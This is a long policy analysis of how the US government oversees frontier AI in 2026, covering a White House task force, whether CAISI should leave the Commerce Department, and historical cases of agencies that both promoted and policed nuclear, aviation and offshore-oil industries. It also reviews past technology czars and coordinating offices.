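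The 120-day report is to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The group will look at sectors including finance, energy, transport, agriculture and the emergency services. Jobs aren't among the reported topics, which is a gap because the main justification for the office is its breadth.

Under the charter, the group is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. It is also to strengthen the government's response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. These instructions may conflict, because a general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress. In the meantime, Michael's job is to build a channel for early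 warnings.

At the October meeting, the group also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". The last should cover the rogue agents. It is sensible for a group of lawyers and administrators to request a scientific study, but this one won't be fully independent of the task force, because Sacks co-chairs the council, according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, and he also takes part in the task force.

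The charter meeting put Clayton and Cairncross in charge of a working group to follow up on the accord. Clayton said afterwards that the task force had "a protocol and path" for ensuring that companies carried it out (RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The February report could still list which companies have hired auditors and set up board committees.

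### New people in November

Several of the people in this arrangement changed within two months. Stephen Miller became White House chief of staff, so the task force now reports to him and the president. An unnamed person cited in the Wall Street Journal report said that one of Miller's first tasks was to replace Cairncross, and that Trump thought the cyber director lacked the credentials for the job. The administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer and a former cybersecurity executive, to succeed Cairncross.

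Banks, airlines and federal agencies had also suffered outages in the preceding weeks, caused by patches for flaws that AI had found. Democrats accused the administration of explaining the outages too slowly and deferring too much to technology companies. The June order was meant to prevent this sort of problem by having the Treasury's clearinghouse coordinate the distribution of patches. It is unclear whether the faulty patches went through the clearinghouse. Either way, several departments and industries had the same problem at once, and the White House was slow to explain it to the public.

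On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would run the cyber director's office until the Senate confirmed Davies. He would then be responsible for intelligence, AI and cybersecurity at once. This could speed up decisions, and Clayton had worked closely with both Cairncross and Davies. But the accord's working group was supposed to have leaders from two offices, which for now have the same head. If CAISI's senior officials moved under the cyber director as planned in October, they report partly to him too.

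### Critics in Congress and outside

Representative Lori Trahan objects that the task force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or was an exercise in public relations. Both have their own bills to promote, so they would be unlikely to call a task force sufficient. Still, the changes in November support Trahan's point about durability, as does Clayton's appointment. In June Trump withdrew Clayton's nomination as intelligence director to put pressure on the Senate over an unrelated post, according to The Bulwark, and Clayton took office only in August. An official who depends on the president's favour can lose authority for reasons unrelated to AI.

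The administration answers that existing law is enough to begin with. Kupor points to product liability and corporate responsibility, and says that companies which believe they can't control their products should take those laws seriously. Clayton expects rules to emerge from discussion, as they did in finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, worked out risk models with the industry. But both agencies have statutory authority, permanent examiners and the power to punish. Banks discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve knowing that it can restrict their business. Clayton's comparison therefore supports a technical regulator more than it supports the office he leads.

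The order has also drawn complaints about secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that an intelligence agency will use a classified test to decide which models need scrutiny. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for lawmakers. Smaller companies and outside researchers will struggle to find out how the NSA set its threshold or whether it applies the threshold consistently. The choice of the intelligence director to run what DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, calls domestic technology and economic policy probably won't reassure them.

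Some of this secrecy is justified, as Hickok acknowledges, because an adversary who saw the test could learn which attacks the government can and can't detect. But the NSA could keep the test secret and still tell Congress how many models had crossed the threshold and what happened to them.

A critic quoted by PBS called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent" that the government could use against a company it was in a dispute with, such as Anthropic. The order's defenders can reply that no company has to take part, but that reply has been weaker since 12 June, when Commerce showed that it could take a model offline.

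The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to establish testing standards and a clear structure of leadership and accountability. It also points out that CISA, one of the three agencies that share responsibility for the classified test, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration. A coordinator can bring the agencies together, but that won't achieve much if one of them lacks the staff to do its share.

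### Who coordinates and who judges

The need for someone in the White House to coordinate this work is hard to dispute. Even with a strong safety agency, somebody would have to tell the people who issue visas about a rogue agent's applications. Whether the coordinator should also decide if a model is safe is a separate question.

Coordinating departments and evaluating models require different skills. A coordinator has to know which departments a problem affects, settle their disputes and make them meet deadlines. An evaluator has to know whether a failed test reflects a weak model or a weak test. Clayton was a securities regulator and a federal prosecutor before he became intelligence director, which prepared him reasonably well to coordinate but gave him little preparation for evaluating models. If the White House removed Cairncross because he lacked credentials, it apparently thinks they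 matter.

There is still a case for combining the roles. A decision about a model with large military or economic consequences will reach the president however oversight is organised, and voters can hold him responsible for it. The intelligence director also knows things that a testing agency may not, such as how close a Chinese laboratory is to the same capability. If the White House can overrule the evaluator anyway, a separate judgment may only add delay.

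This argument confuses a finding with a decision. Testers may find that a model can break into a well-defended bank without help in six attempts out of ten. An elected government is entitled to decide that the United States should release the model anyway because a rival will have something similar next month. But if the same office produces both the finding and the decision, it can soften the finding until the decision looks easy, even without being dishonest. Clayton has said publicly that no American should think a pause is a good strategy, so a test result that pointed towards a pause would put him in an awkward position before anyone had discussed it.

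So far the task force has mostly stuck to coordination. It has commissioned a study, started on a reporting channel and taken on the accord, but it doesn't approve models. Kupor's outline would also divide the work sensibly by having outside auditors report to company boards while officials check the results and enforce the law. The danger is that the next urgent decision, like the one on Mythos, will fall to whoever can reach the president first. The February report could recommend that nobody advise him on a particular model without a written finding from the government's testers, and that Congress receive the finding too, in classified form if necessary. Trump could order both without a new law.

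## What happened when one agency both promoted and policed an industry

Proposals to take CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, assume that an office told to both promote and police an industry will neglect the policing. Economists have a theory of why this happens, and governments have reorganised nuclear, aviation and oil agencies because they believed it does. The results of those reorganisations are mixed, and both supporters and opponents of moving CAISI can cite them.

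### Why promotion crowds out safety

The theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them much better than others. Critics of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, for example, argue that teachers will drill the basic skills in the tests and spend less time on creative thinking. This can happen even if teachers care about creative thinking, because more time on one task leaves less for the other.

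The same logic applies to an agency that both promotes an industry and polices its safety. Call its effort on promotion p and its effort on safety s. Congress and the president reward it with money, praise and freedom from hostile hearings. Promotion earns 3 per unit because everyone can see new plants and new jobs. Safety earns only 1, since it is hard to give anyone credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Effort gets harder as the agency does more of it, and costs (p + s)²/2 in total. The agency therefore chooses p and s to make this as large as possible:

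3p + s − (p + s)²/2

A unit of effort is equally burdensome on either task, and promotion always brings a larger reward, so the agency does no safety work (s = 0). It increases promotion until the reward from one more unit equals the added burden, which happens at p = 3.

If two agencies split the tasks, each bears only the burden of its own effort, which equals that effort squared over 2. The promoter maximises 3p − p²/2 and still chooses p = 3. The safety agency maximises s − s²/2 and chooses s = 1, so safety improves without reducing promotion.

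This gain requires more capacity. The second agency raises total effort from 3 to 4, and someone has to pay for the extra staff. In this example, a single agency would get the same result if its safety division had its own staff and budget that the agency's head couldn't move to promotion. If Congress took the safety agency's one unit of effort from the promoters instead of adding it, promotion would fall to 2.

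The example also assumes that people doing one kind of work learn nothing useful for the other. In practice, an engineer who has helped a company design a reactor knows a good deal about how it could fail. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that tasks such as producing output and maintaining its quality can't always be separated. If the new safety agency loses touch with the promoters' engineers and its work costs twice as much as a result, it maximises s − s² and chooses s = 1/2, so half of the improvement disappears.

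Congress could change the agency's rewards without changing its structure. If it cut the reward for promotion to 1, the agency would have no preference between the two tasks, but its total effort would fall from 3 to 1. If it raised the reward for safety to 4, the agency would do 4 units of safety work and no promotion, which is roughly the position of a regulator that gets blamed for every accident and never for a delay.

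### Agencies with several goals

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber applied this theory to the federal government. He argued that agencies do worst on hard-to-measure goals that interfere with easily measured ones. This can happen even if an agency's leaders want exactly what Congress wants and no company has improper influence over them. Rules against capture, such as limits on taking jobs in the industry, therefore won't cure mission conflict.

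Economists and political scientists most often suggest splitting the agency, but Biber thinks this remedy has a limited role because many goals are too closely connected to separate. If separate agencies handled logging, mining and recreation on the same public land, somebody would still have to decide who could use which valley, and would face the original conflict again. A White House office that had to choose between a safety agency's advice and a trade agency's would be in the same position.

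Another option is to leave the decision with the same agency and have an outside agency argue for the neglected goal. The best-studied example is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams. FERC was supposed to consider the environment but for years concentrated on approving licences quickly. In 1986 Congress told it to take the recommendations of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously and to publish its reasons when it rejected them.

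*Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) examined 933 recommendations for 72 dams that FERC relicensed between 1980 and 1996, and found that the new law changed FERC's decisions considerably, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. According to Biber, *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (2005), by J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, also found that FERC attached more environmental conditions to licences after the law, and that this was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.

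DeShazo and Freeman left the effect of lawsuits out of their analysis, so fear of the courts may explain part of the change. Biber also doubts that advice alone would work as well when the stakes were higher, and he notes that agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other. DeShazo and Freeman's study is still some of the better evidence on the question, because they could compare how one agency treated hundreds of similar recommendations before and after a change in the law.

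### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

The AEC's two jobs conflicted over emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its cooling water, a back-up system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small tests in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water never reached the model core. The AEC kept licensing reactors under interim rules, and at hearings in 1972 and 1973 some of its own researchers said they doubted those rules were good enough. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, had already told the industry that the AEC was not there to promote it, but he couldn't change the statute that gave the agency that job.

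In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress split the AEC, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy. No accident had forced Congress to act, so there was no accident inquiry into the AEC before the split.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC more than four years after the AEC was split up. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and brought their habits with them.

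Some of the problem remained in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the hole sooner. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the aviation regulator, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to promote flying as well as make it safe. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested in an internal report that the agency re-examine whether the airline was fit to fly.

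The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, traced the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo hold. In its 1997 report, it blamed the airline, a maintenance contractor and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. The board had recommended these measures after a similar fire in 1988, but the FAA rejected them as too expensive for the benefit.

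By then, Congress had already made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed most of the promotional language from its mandate, in October 1996. But as Biber's notes show, the law still directed the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

American flying then became much safer. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Better equipment, training and sharing of safety data contributed too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new mandate.

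The Boeing 737 MAX is the main evidence that it didn't achieve enough. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, who acted for the government but were paid by the company. The House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

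The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to excuse. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Congress had changed the FAA's mandate more than 20 years earlier, so a leftover duty to promote aviation is a weak explanation for the agency's poor oversight of Boeing. Its dependence on Boeing's staff and information is a better one. Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers' employees, and expanded that delegation in a law signed only weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 it partly reversed course, requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and penalising managers who interfere with them. In January 2024, a panel blew out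 of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the safety board again found the FAA's oversight of Boeing ineffective.

### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) by order in 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and policed the safety of their rigs. This was the purest mission conflict of the American cases, because every new well brought the government revenue that the agency could measure.

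On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing several million barrels of oil. The national commission on the spill concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had become the dominant aim of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Companies had moved into much deeper and more dangerous water, but MMS had not added the engineers it needed to oversee this drilling. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Before the explosion, the rig's crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well was leaking. MMS rules neither required the test nor explained how to do it.

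About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Carrigan 2012, *Structured to Fail?*). The department moved royalty collection to a separate office in October 2010 and split leasing from safety a year later. The commission wanted a safety agency whose head served a fixed term, so that a new administration couldn't simply replace an inconvenient agency head, but Congress never created it.

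The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, the bureau relaxed parts of the well-safety rule it had adopted three years earlier. It did not sell leases or collect royalties, but it still answered to an Interior Secretary and an administration that wanted more drilling.

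The political scientist Christopher Carrigan, who studied MMS, thinks critics overestimated the effect of its structure. He argues that the preferences of politicians and the public also shape which mission an agency with several puts first. Politicians of both parties had supported more offshore drilling, and voters liked cheap fuel. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure, though it might have had its own reasons to object.

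### Japan's nuclear regulator

Until 2012, Japan regulated nuclear power through the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In its review of Carrigan's later book, the Cato Institute describes NISA as both promoting and overseeing the industry. However, another part of the ministry did most of the promotion. It and NISA answered to the same minister, and officials moved between the two during their careers.

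On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made in its July 2012 report. It found that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that the company had not acted on the risk, but didn't order it to. The commission said the regulators had been captured, partly because the company knew so much more than they did.

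Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so they had less reason to please future bosses.

The new authority has been much stricter. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga plant. Of the four reforms, this one changed the regulator's behaviour most clearly. It also went furthest, changing the minister, the career path and the rules together.

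The authority's strictness helped keep Japan's reactors closed for years. The country generated no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015, and only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2025. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that higher electricity prices after the accident led to at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold by 2014, because people heated their homes less. Courts, local governments and public opinion also kept reactors closed, so the authority was responsible for only part of the harm.

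### When the separate regulator says no too often

Some inquiries found the American NRC too close to the industry, but critics say it is so cautious that it has helped to stop the industry growing. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC did not issue its final rule certifying the design until January 2023. The NRC charges applicants around $300 an hour for such reviews, so the company, not the agency, pays for a slow one.

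The complaint has support in both parties. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 by 393 votes to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The act cut fees for advanced reactors and ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new statement that refers to "enabling" the safe use of the technology.

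President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 May 2025. He gave the NRC 18 months to decide on each application for a new reactor, told it to reconsider its radiation standards and ordered cuts to its staff. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

That figure doesn't show that the NRC was the main cause. American utilities began cancelling reactors in the 1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Natural gas later became cheap. The two reactors that did open, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, largely because of construction problems. The evidence for delay in individual reviews is much better than the evidence that the NRC alone held back nuclear power.

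Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, saw the ADVANCE Act as a step back towards the AEC's dual role and cited the FAA as a warning. He has a point about the direction, because fifty years after separating promotion from safety, Congress told the safety agency to consider promotion again, though in much weaker terms than the 1954 Act. It is too early to say whether the new deadlines have made reactors less safe.

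### What else a split can lose

An agency that gives up one of its roles can also lose information. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, whose main job is monetary policy. Critics said the Fed had paid too little attention to banks and might set interest rates to protect those it supervised. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that its expertise made it especially well suited to oversee large banks. Other defenders said that close contact with banks gave it better data for setting monetary policy.

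Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but gave consumer protection to a new bureau with no other mission. The bureau is formally part of the Fed, but the president appoints its head. This division roughly fits the theory, since the tasks that benefit most from shared information stayed together.

A formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) supports that choice. Staff with two missions are less sure which comes first, and this harms their work, but one organisation can still do better than two if the tasks need close coordination. For example, an export-control office might learn from a chip company's licence applications which foreign AI laboratory is about to catch up. Testers in another department might wait weeks for that information or never receive it.

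### Cases chosen because they failed

People remember these agencies because something went wrong with them, so their histories can show how mission conflict works but not how often it leads to disaster. To estimate that, one would also need to look at agencies that combined promotion and safety without incident, and at agencies that had a single mission and failed anyway, such as the FAA after 1996. The Food and Drug Administration might be an example of a successful combination. Congress has left it responsible both for keeping unsafe drugs off the market and for getting good ones to patients quickly.

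Another reason for caution is that three of the reforms came before the official inquiries had reported. Salazar announced the end of MMS about eight months before the national commission reported. Congress changed the FAA's mandate ten months before the safety board published its findings on ValuJet, and Japan's parliament passed the law replacing NISA two weeks before its own commission reported. The AEC had no comparable inquiry. Politicians under pressure can reorganise an agency within months, but hiring a hundred good engineers takes years, so splitting may be popular partly because it is easy to announce.

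The inquiries later supported the diagnosis for MMS and NISA, but the safety board's findings on ValuJet concerned cargo holds and contractors more than the wording of the FAA's mandate.

Carrigan's work deals with the selection problem better because he did not start from disasters. For his 2012 dissertation, he compared a broad set of federal agencies using scores the White House budget office had given their programmes. Regulators that also had other jobs met their goals less well than those that didn't. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programmes also performed worse.

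Carrigan found that agencies struggled largely because they had to support and restrain the same people or companies, which left staff unsure of their priorities. The number of jobs an agency had explained only part of the problem. An agency that inspects mines and publishes maps would face less conflict between its jobs than one that inspects mines and helps mining companies expand.

These results support the conventional view, but the scores measured progress towards official goals, not the risk of a rare catastrophe. Congress may also give several missions to agencies whose work is already difficult. Overall, a duty to promote an industry probably weakens safety work on average, but the evidence that removing the duty will be enough is much weaker.

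### From reactors and aircraft to AI models

AI has almost the same measurement problem. A new model brings in customers and revenue within days, and politicians can point to its lead over Chinese rivals. If testers persuade a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before release, there is usually no visible result. Staff at an office responsible for both promoting and policing AI will feel pressure to favour release, even if they are honest and competent.

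CAISI's position is most like NISA's. It is a technical unit in a department whose minister has a mission to promote growth, and the officials who restrict the technology answer to the same person as those who promote it. Unlike NISA, it has no power to approve or block anything, so any conflict of interest would show up in what it chooses to test, how it words its findings and whether anyone else can read them. Without that power, it also can't yet repeat the NRC's slow approvals.

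Under the Great American AI Act draft, a developer would hire and pay the private auditor that checks it, much as Boeing paid the engineers who acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX. The draft is stricter than the old aviation system because the auditors would work for separate firms and could lose their licences. But the centre that licensed them would still need enough engineers of its own to notice a lenient audit. MMS inspectors could not keep up with offshore drilling technology, and frontier AI changes much faster than that technology did.

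Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. A reactor can run for 60 years, so its owner may survive a six-year review, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended. Approving an unsafe model can also be harder to undo than approving an unsafe aircraft. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers.

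FERC's experience suggests a smaller reform than creating a new regulator. Congress could leave decisions about releases with Commerce but require it to respond publicly to the testers' findings, with sensitive details removed. But the agencies that pressed FERC did not answer to its chairman, whereas CAISI's director answers to the Commerce Secretary. That is a good reason to move CAISI out of Commerce, even if it never gains any power over developers, because its staff could then disagree with the secretary without him being their boss.

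## What technology czars and coordinating offices have achieved

A president who doesn't want to reorganise departments can appoint someone to coordinate them. Critics think such jobs are mostly for show, because an official without statutory powers, a budget or a large staff can't make a department do anything. Supporters reply that departments cooperate with someone who clearly speaks for the president.

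In *Czars in the White House*, the political scientists Vaughn and Villalobos study czars from the energy czar of the mid-1970s to Barack Obama's appointees. They argue that presidents use czars to get round partisan deadlock and to manage a complicated government. In *The Policy Czar Debate* (2012), they called the results of Obama's czars a "mixed bag" and judged that the political and organisational drawbacks had outweighed the benefits.

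Four features might explain why some coordinators achieve more than others. The first is a basis in statute, since a later president can revoke an executive order but not a law. The second is control over budgets, which gives departments a reason to comply, and the third is a fixed deadline, which makes delay obvious. The fourth is the president's attention, because officials respond faster to a coordinator if they expect the president to hear about it. These features overlap, since a president who cares about a problem can also find money for it and set deadlines.

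### The Year 2000 council

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. President Clinton's executive order *Year 2000 Conversion* (White House, 1998) set up a council to coordinate the repairs. The council's chair was John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget.

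The order made Koskinen an Assistant to the President. It required agency heads to give the problem their highest priority, lend him staff and send a representative who could commit the agency's resources. He and OMB's director had to report to Clinton at least every three months. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalled insisting on representatives who could decide on the spot, because there was no time to check with headquarters. He also invited the independent regulators, which usually keep their distance from the White House, and they all joined.

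Koskinen, the year 2000 czar, had no authority over banks, power companies or state governments. "There's no way for me or the federal government to manage this problem," he said in Government Executive's *Koskinen* (1998). He didn't control the money either. In August 1998 he warned that a budget fight between Clinton and Congress could doom the work, according to Route Fifty's *Squabbles over date code funding threaten fixes, year 2000 czar says* (1998). Congress approved $3.35 billion in emergency funding that October, but the Office of Management and Budget reviewed the agencies' requests for it.

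Koskinen worked mostly by persuasion. The council set up more than 25 working groups, which formed partnerships with over 250 organisations. Companies feared that sharing information about faulty systems would expose them to antitrust and liability suits, and Koskinen helped persuade Congress to give them limited protection. Senators have proposed a similar exemption for sharing AI safety information. Koskinen also advised governors and company presidents to ask their senior staff at every meeting how the repairs were going.

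The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that this leadership was one of the major reasons for success. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that 21% of the main agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% by December 1999. The Defense Department briefly lost information from an intelligence satellite, and wind-shear warning systems failed at eight sites for about two hours. Most other federal failures were minor. Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) puts the cost of the repairs to the federal government at about $8.4 billion. OMB had estimated $4.7 billion in February 1998.

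Koskinen can't take all the credit, because OMB had demanded quarterly reports since May 1997, months before his appointment, and Congress held over 100 hearings and graded the agencies. Countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so the danger may have been smaller than feared and some of the American repairs unnecessary. Still, the agencies had a very good record of doing what the White House asked.

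The problem also suited a coordinator unusually well. The deadline of 1 January 2000 was fixed, everyone agreed on what success meant, and the council could close when the work was done, as it did that spring. GAO thought the government's other computer problems needed more than a temporary council, and suggested that Congress create a permanent federal chief information officer. According to GAO, a 2002 law gave much the same job to a new office inside OMB.

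### The drug-policy office

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy in 1988. Its director, often called the drug czar, has statutory authority, a permanent staff and a formal say in other agencies' budgets.

Agencies send their drug budgets to the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy as well as to their own superiors. The office's director certifies whether each request is large enough to carry out the national drug strategy. If a request is too small, the director must recommend a programme or a sum that would make it adequate. By law, the department must comply before it sends its budget to the Office of Management and Budget.

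GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) traced the drug office's review of budget requests for 1999. The office ruled on requests from 14 departments and agencies and rejected only the Defense Department's. It wanted Defense to add $141 million to the $809 million it had planned. The Defense Secretary replied that this was excessive, although the law required him to comply, and the drug office appealed to OMB and the president. Defense eventually requested $883 million, including about $75 million for three of the four programmes the drug office had asked for.

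GAO studied three other agencies in detail, and certification didn't increase any of their proposed budgets. The health department did add about $192 million after the drug office drafted a letter rejecting its request, but OMB then cut other money for preventing and treating drug abuse. The certification power was therefore useful mainly for taking disputes to OMB and the president, who made the decisions.

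The office has also struggled to use the power. GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) found the full certification process impractical, partly because the office had too few staff. That year Clinton gave the director a seat in the Cabinet but cut the office's staff from 146 to 25. In 1994 Congress strengthened the director's influence over funds and personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War on Drugs* (2009). Even so, GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* reports complaints from some agencies that the office's advice came too late to affect their first budget drafts.

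The statute required the Office of National Drug Control Policy to publish a drug strategy every year, but the office issued none in 2017 or 2018, according to Sacco and Finklea (2021) in *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role in Federal Drug*. They say the extent of its influence over other agencies is unclear. A record 107,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2021, according to GAO.

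### Two offices for technology

Obama created the post of US Chief Technology Officer in 2009, and Congress authorised it in January 2017. The officer works in the White House science office, advises the president and promotes new uses of technology in government, but has no control over what departments build.

The failure of HealthCare.gov shows both the weakness and the potential of the chief technology officer's job. The insurance website opened on 1 October 2013 and enrolled six people on its first day. Todd Park had held the post for more than a year, but he told a House committee that he had no detailed knowledge of how the health department had built the site. The White House then put the management expert Jeffrey Zients in charge of repairs and promised that the site would work for most users by the end of November. Park helped recruit engineers from technology companies, and the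 team roughly met the deadline.

Park was as qualified in September as he was in November, but by November the president was watching, there was a public deadline, and the health department could hardly refuse help. In 2014 a new unit in OMB, the US Digital Service, took on this kind of rescue as a permanent job. The post of chief technology officer remained optional, with no confirmed holder from January 2017 to August 2019 or at any point under President Biden.

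The National AI Initiative Office had a firmer legal basis from the start because Congress created it, in a law that took effect on 1 January 2021. The law placed this office in the White House science office too. Its main duties are to support a committee of agencies that fund AI research, assist an outside advisory committee and act as a point of contact. It can't redirect another agency's research money.

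Its first director, Lynne Parker, also co-chaired a task force on giving academic researchers access to computing power and data. The task force published its plan in January 2023, after she had left government. Congress had ordered the study, but nothing came of the plan until Biden issued an executive order giving the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot. The pilot began a year after the plan was published.

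The wider record of federal AI policy in this period was poor. In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford checked what agencies had done about two executive orders and a law on AI. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements, and they blamed this partly on weak senior leadership. Most of the tasks belonged to OMB and the departments, so it would be unfair to blame the AI office for this, but it had existed for nearly two years under a clear statute without solving the problem.

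### The National Cyber Director

The same 2021 law created the position of National Cyber Director, which requires Senate confirmation. The director advises the president, reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets and says whether they fit the national strategy, but can't block them. The law capped the staff at 75. Chris Inglis took office in July 2021 and had little money for staff until November, when Congress gave the office $21 million.

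In March 2023, the office published a national strategy that would make software companies more responsible for insecure products. Its follow-up plan assigned each task to a named agency with a due date. By May 2024, agencies had finished 33 of the 36 tasks due, according to the White House. This is a better record than the AI requirements had, and naming agencies and dates probably helped. But many of the tasks were to publish guidance or start a programme. In February 2024, GAO criticised the strategy for lacking estimates of its cost and measures of whether such work made anyone safer.

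The office had less success with regulators. Companies often had to report the same cyberattack to several agencies under different rules. In 2024 the office supported a Senate bill to make the rules more consistent, including those set by independent regulators, but it didn't pass. Koskinen had persuaded similar regulators to cooperate without a law, but he was asking them to fix a shared fault, which didn't require them to give up control over their rules.

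A statute hasn't protected the director's influence either. The June 2026 order on frontier models only requires other agencies to consult the office, and the White House replaced the director in November.

### David Sacks as AI and crypto czar

The first AI czar was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump named in December 2024 to advise on AI and cryptocurrency. He became a special government employee, a status for temporary advisers who may keep private jobs. According to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down — and into this new role*, such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 12-month period. Sacks held the title for about 14 months, but *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his working days were not consecutive. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked him whether he had exceeded the limit.

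Sacks's investments attracted more criticism. Federal law bars officials, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the ban if it decides that the interest is too small to affect the official's work. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) describes an ethics memo showing that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. The White House gave him one waiver for the crypto interests he kept and, later in 2025, another for AI. The New York Times reported that November that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

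The sales were substantial, so he did not ignore the rules, but the waivers let him advise on an industry in which he still had money. A regulator's staff would rarely be allowed to do that.

#### What he changed

The Week summarises a view in The Verge that Trump followed Sacks's advice in repealing Biden's AI safety orders, lifting export controls on AI chips and threatening to sue states that regulated AI. Sacks deserves less credit or blame for the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's main AI order in July 2024, five months before Trump chose him.

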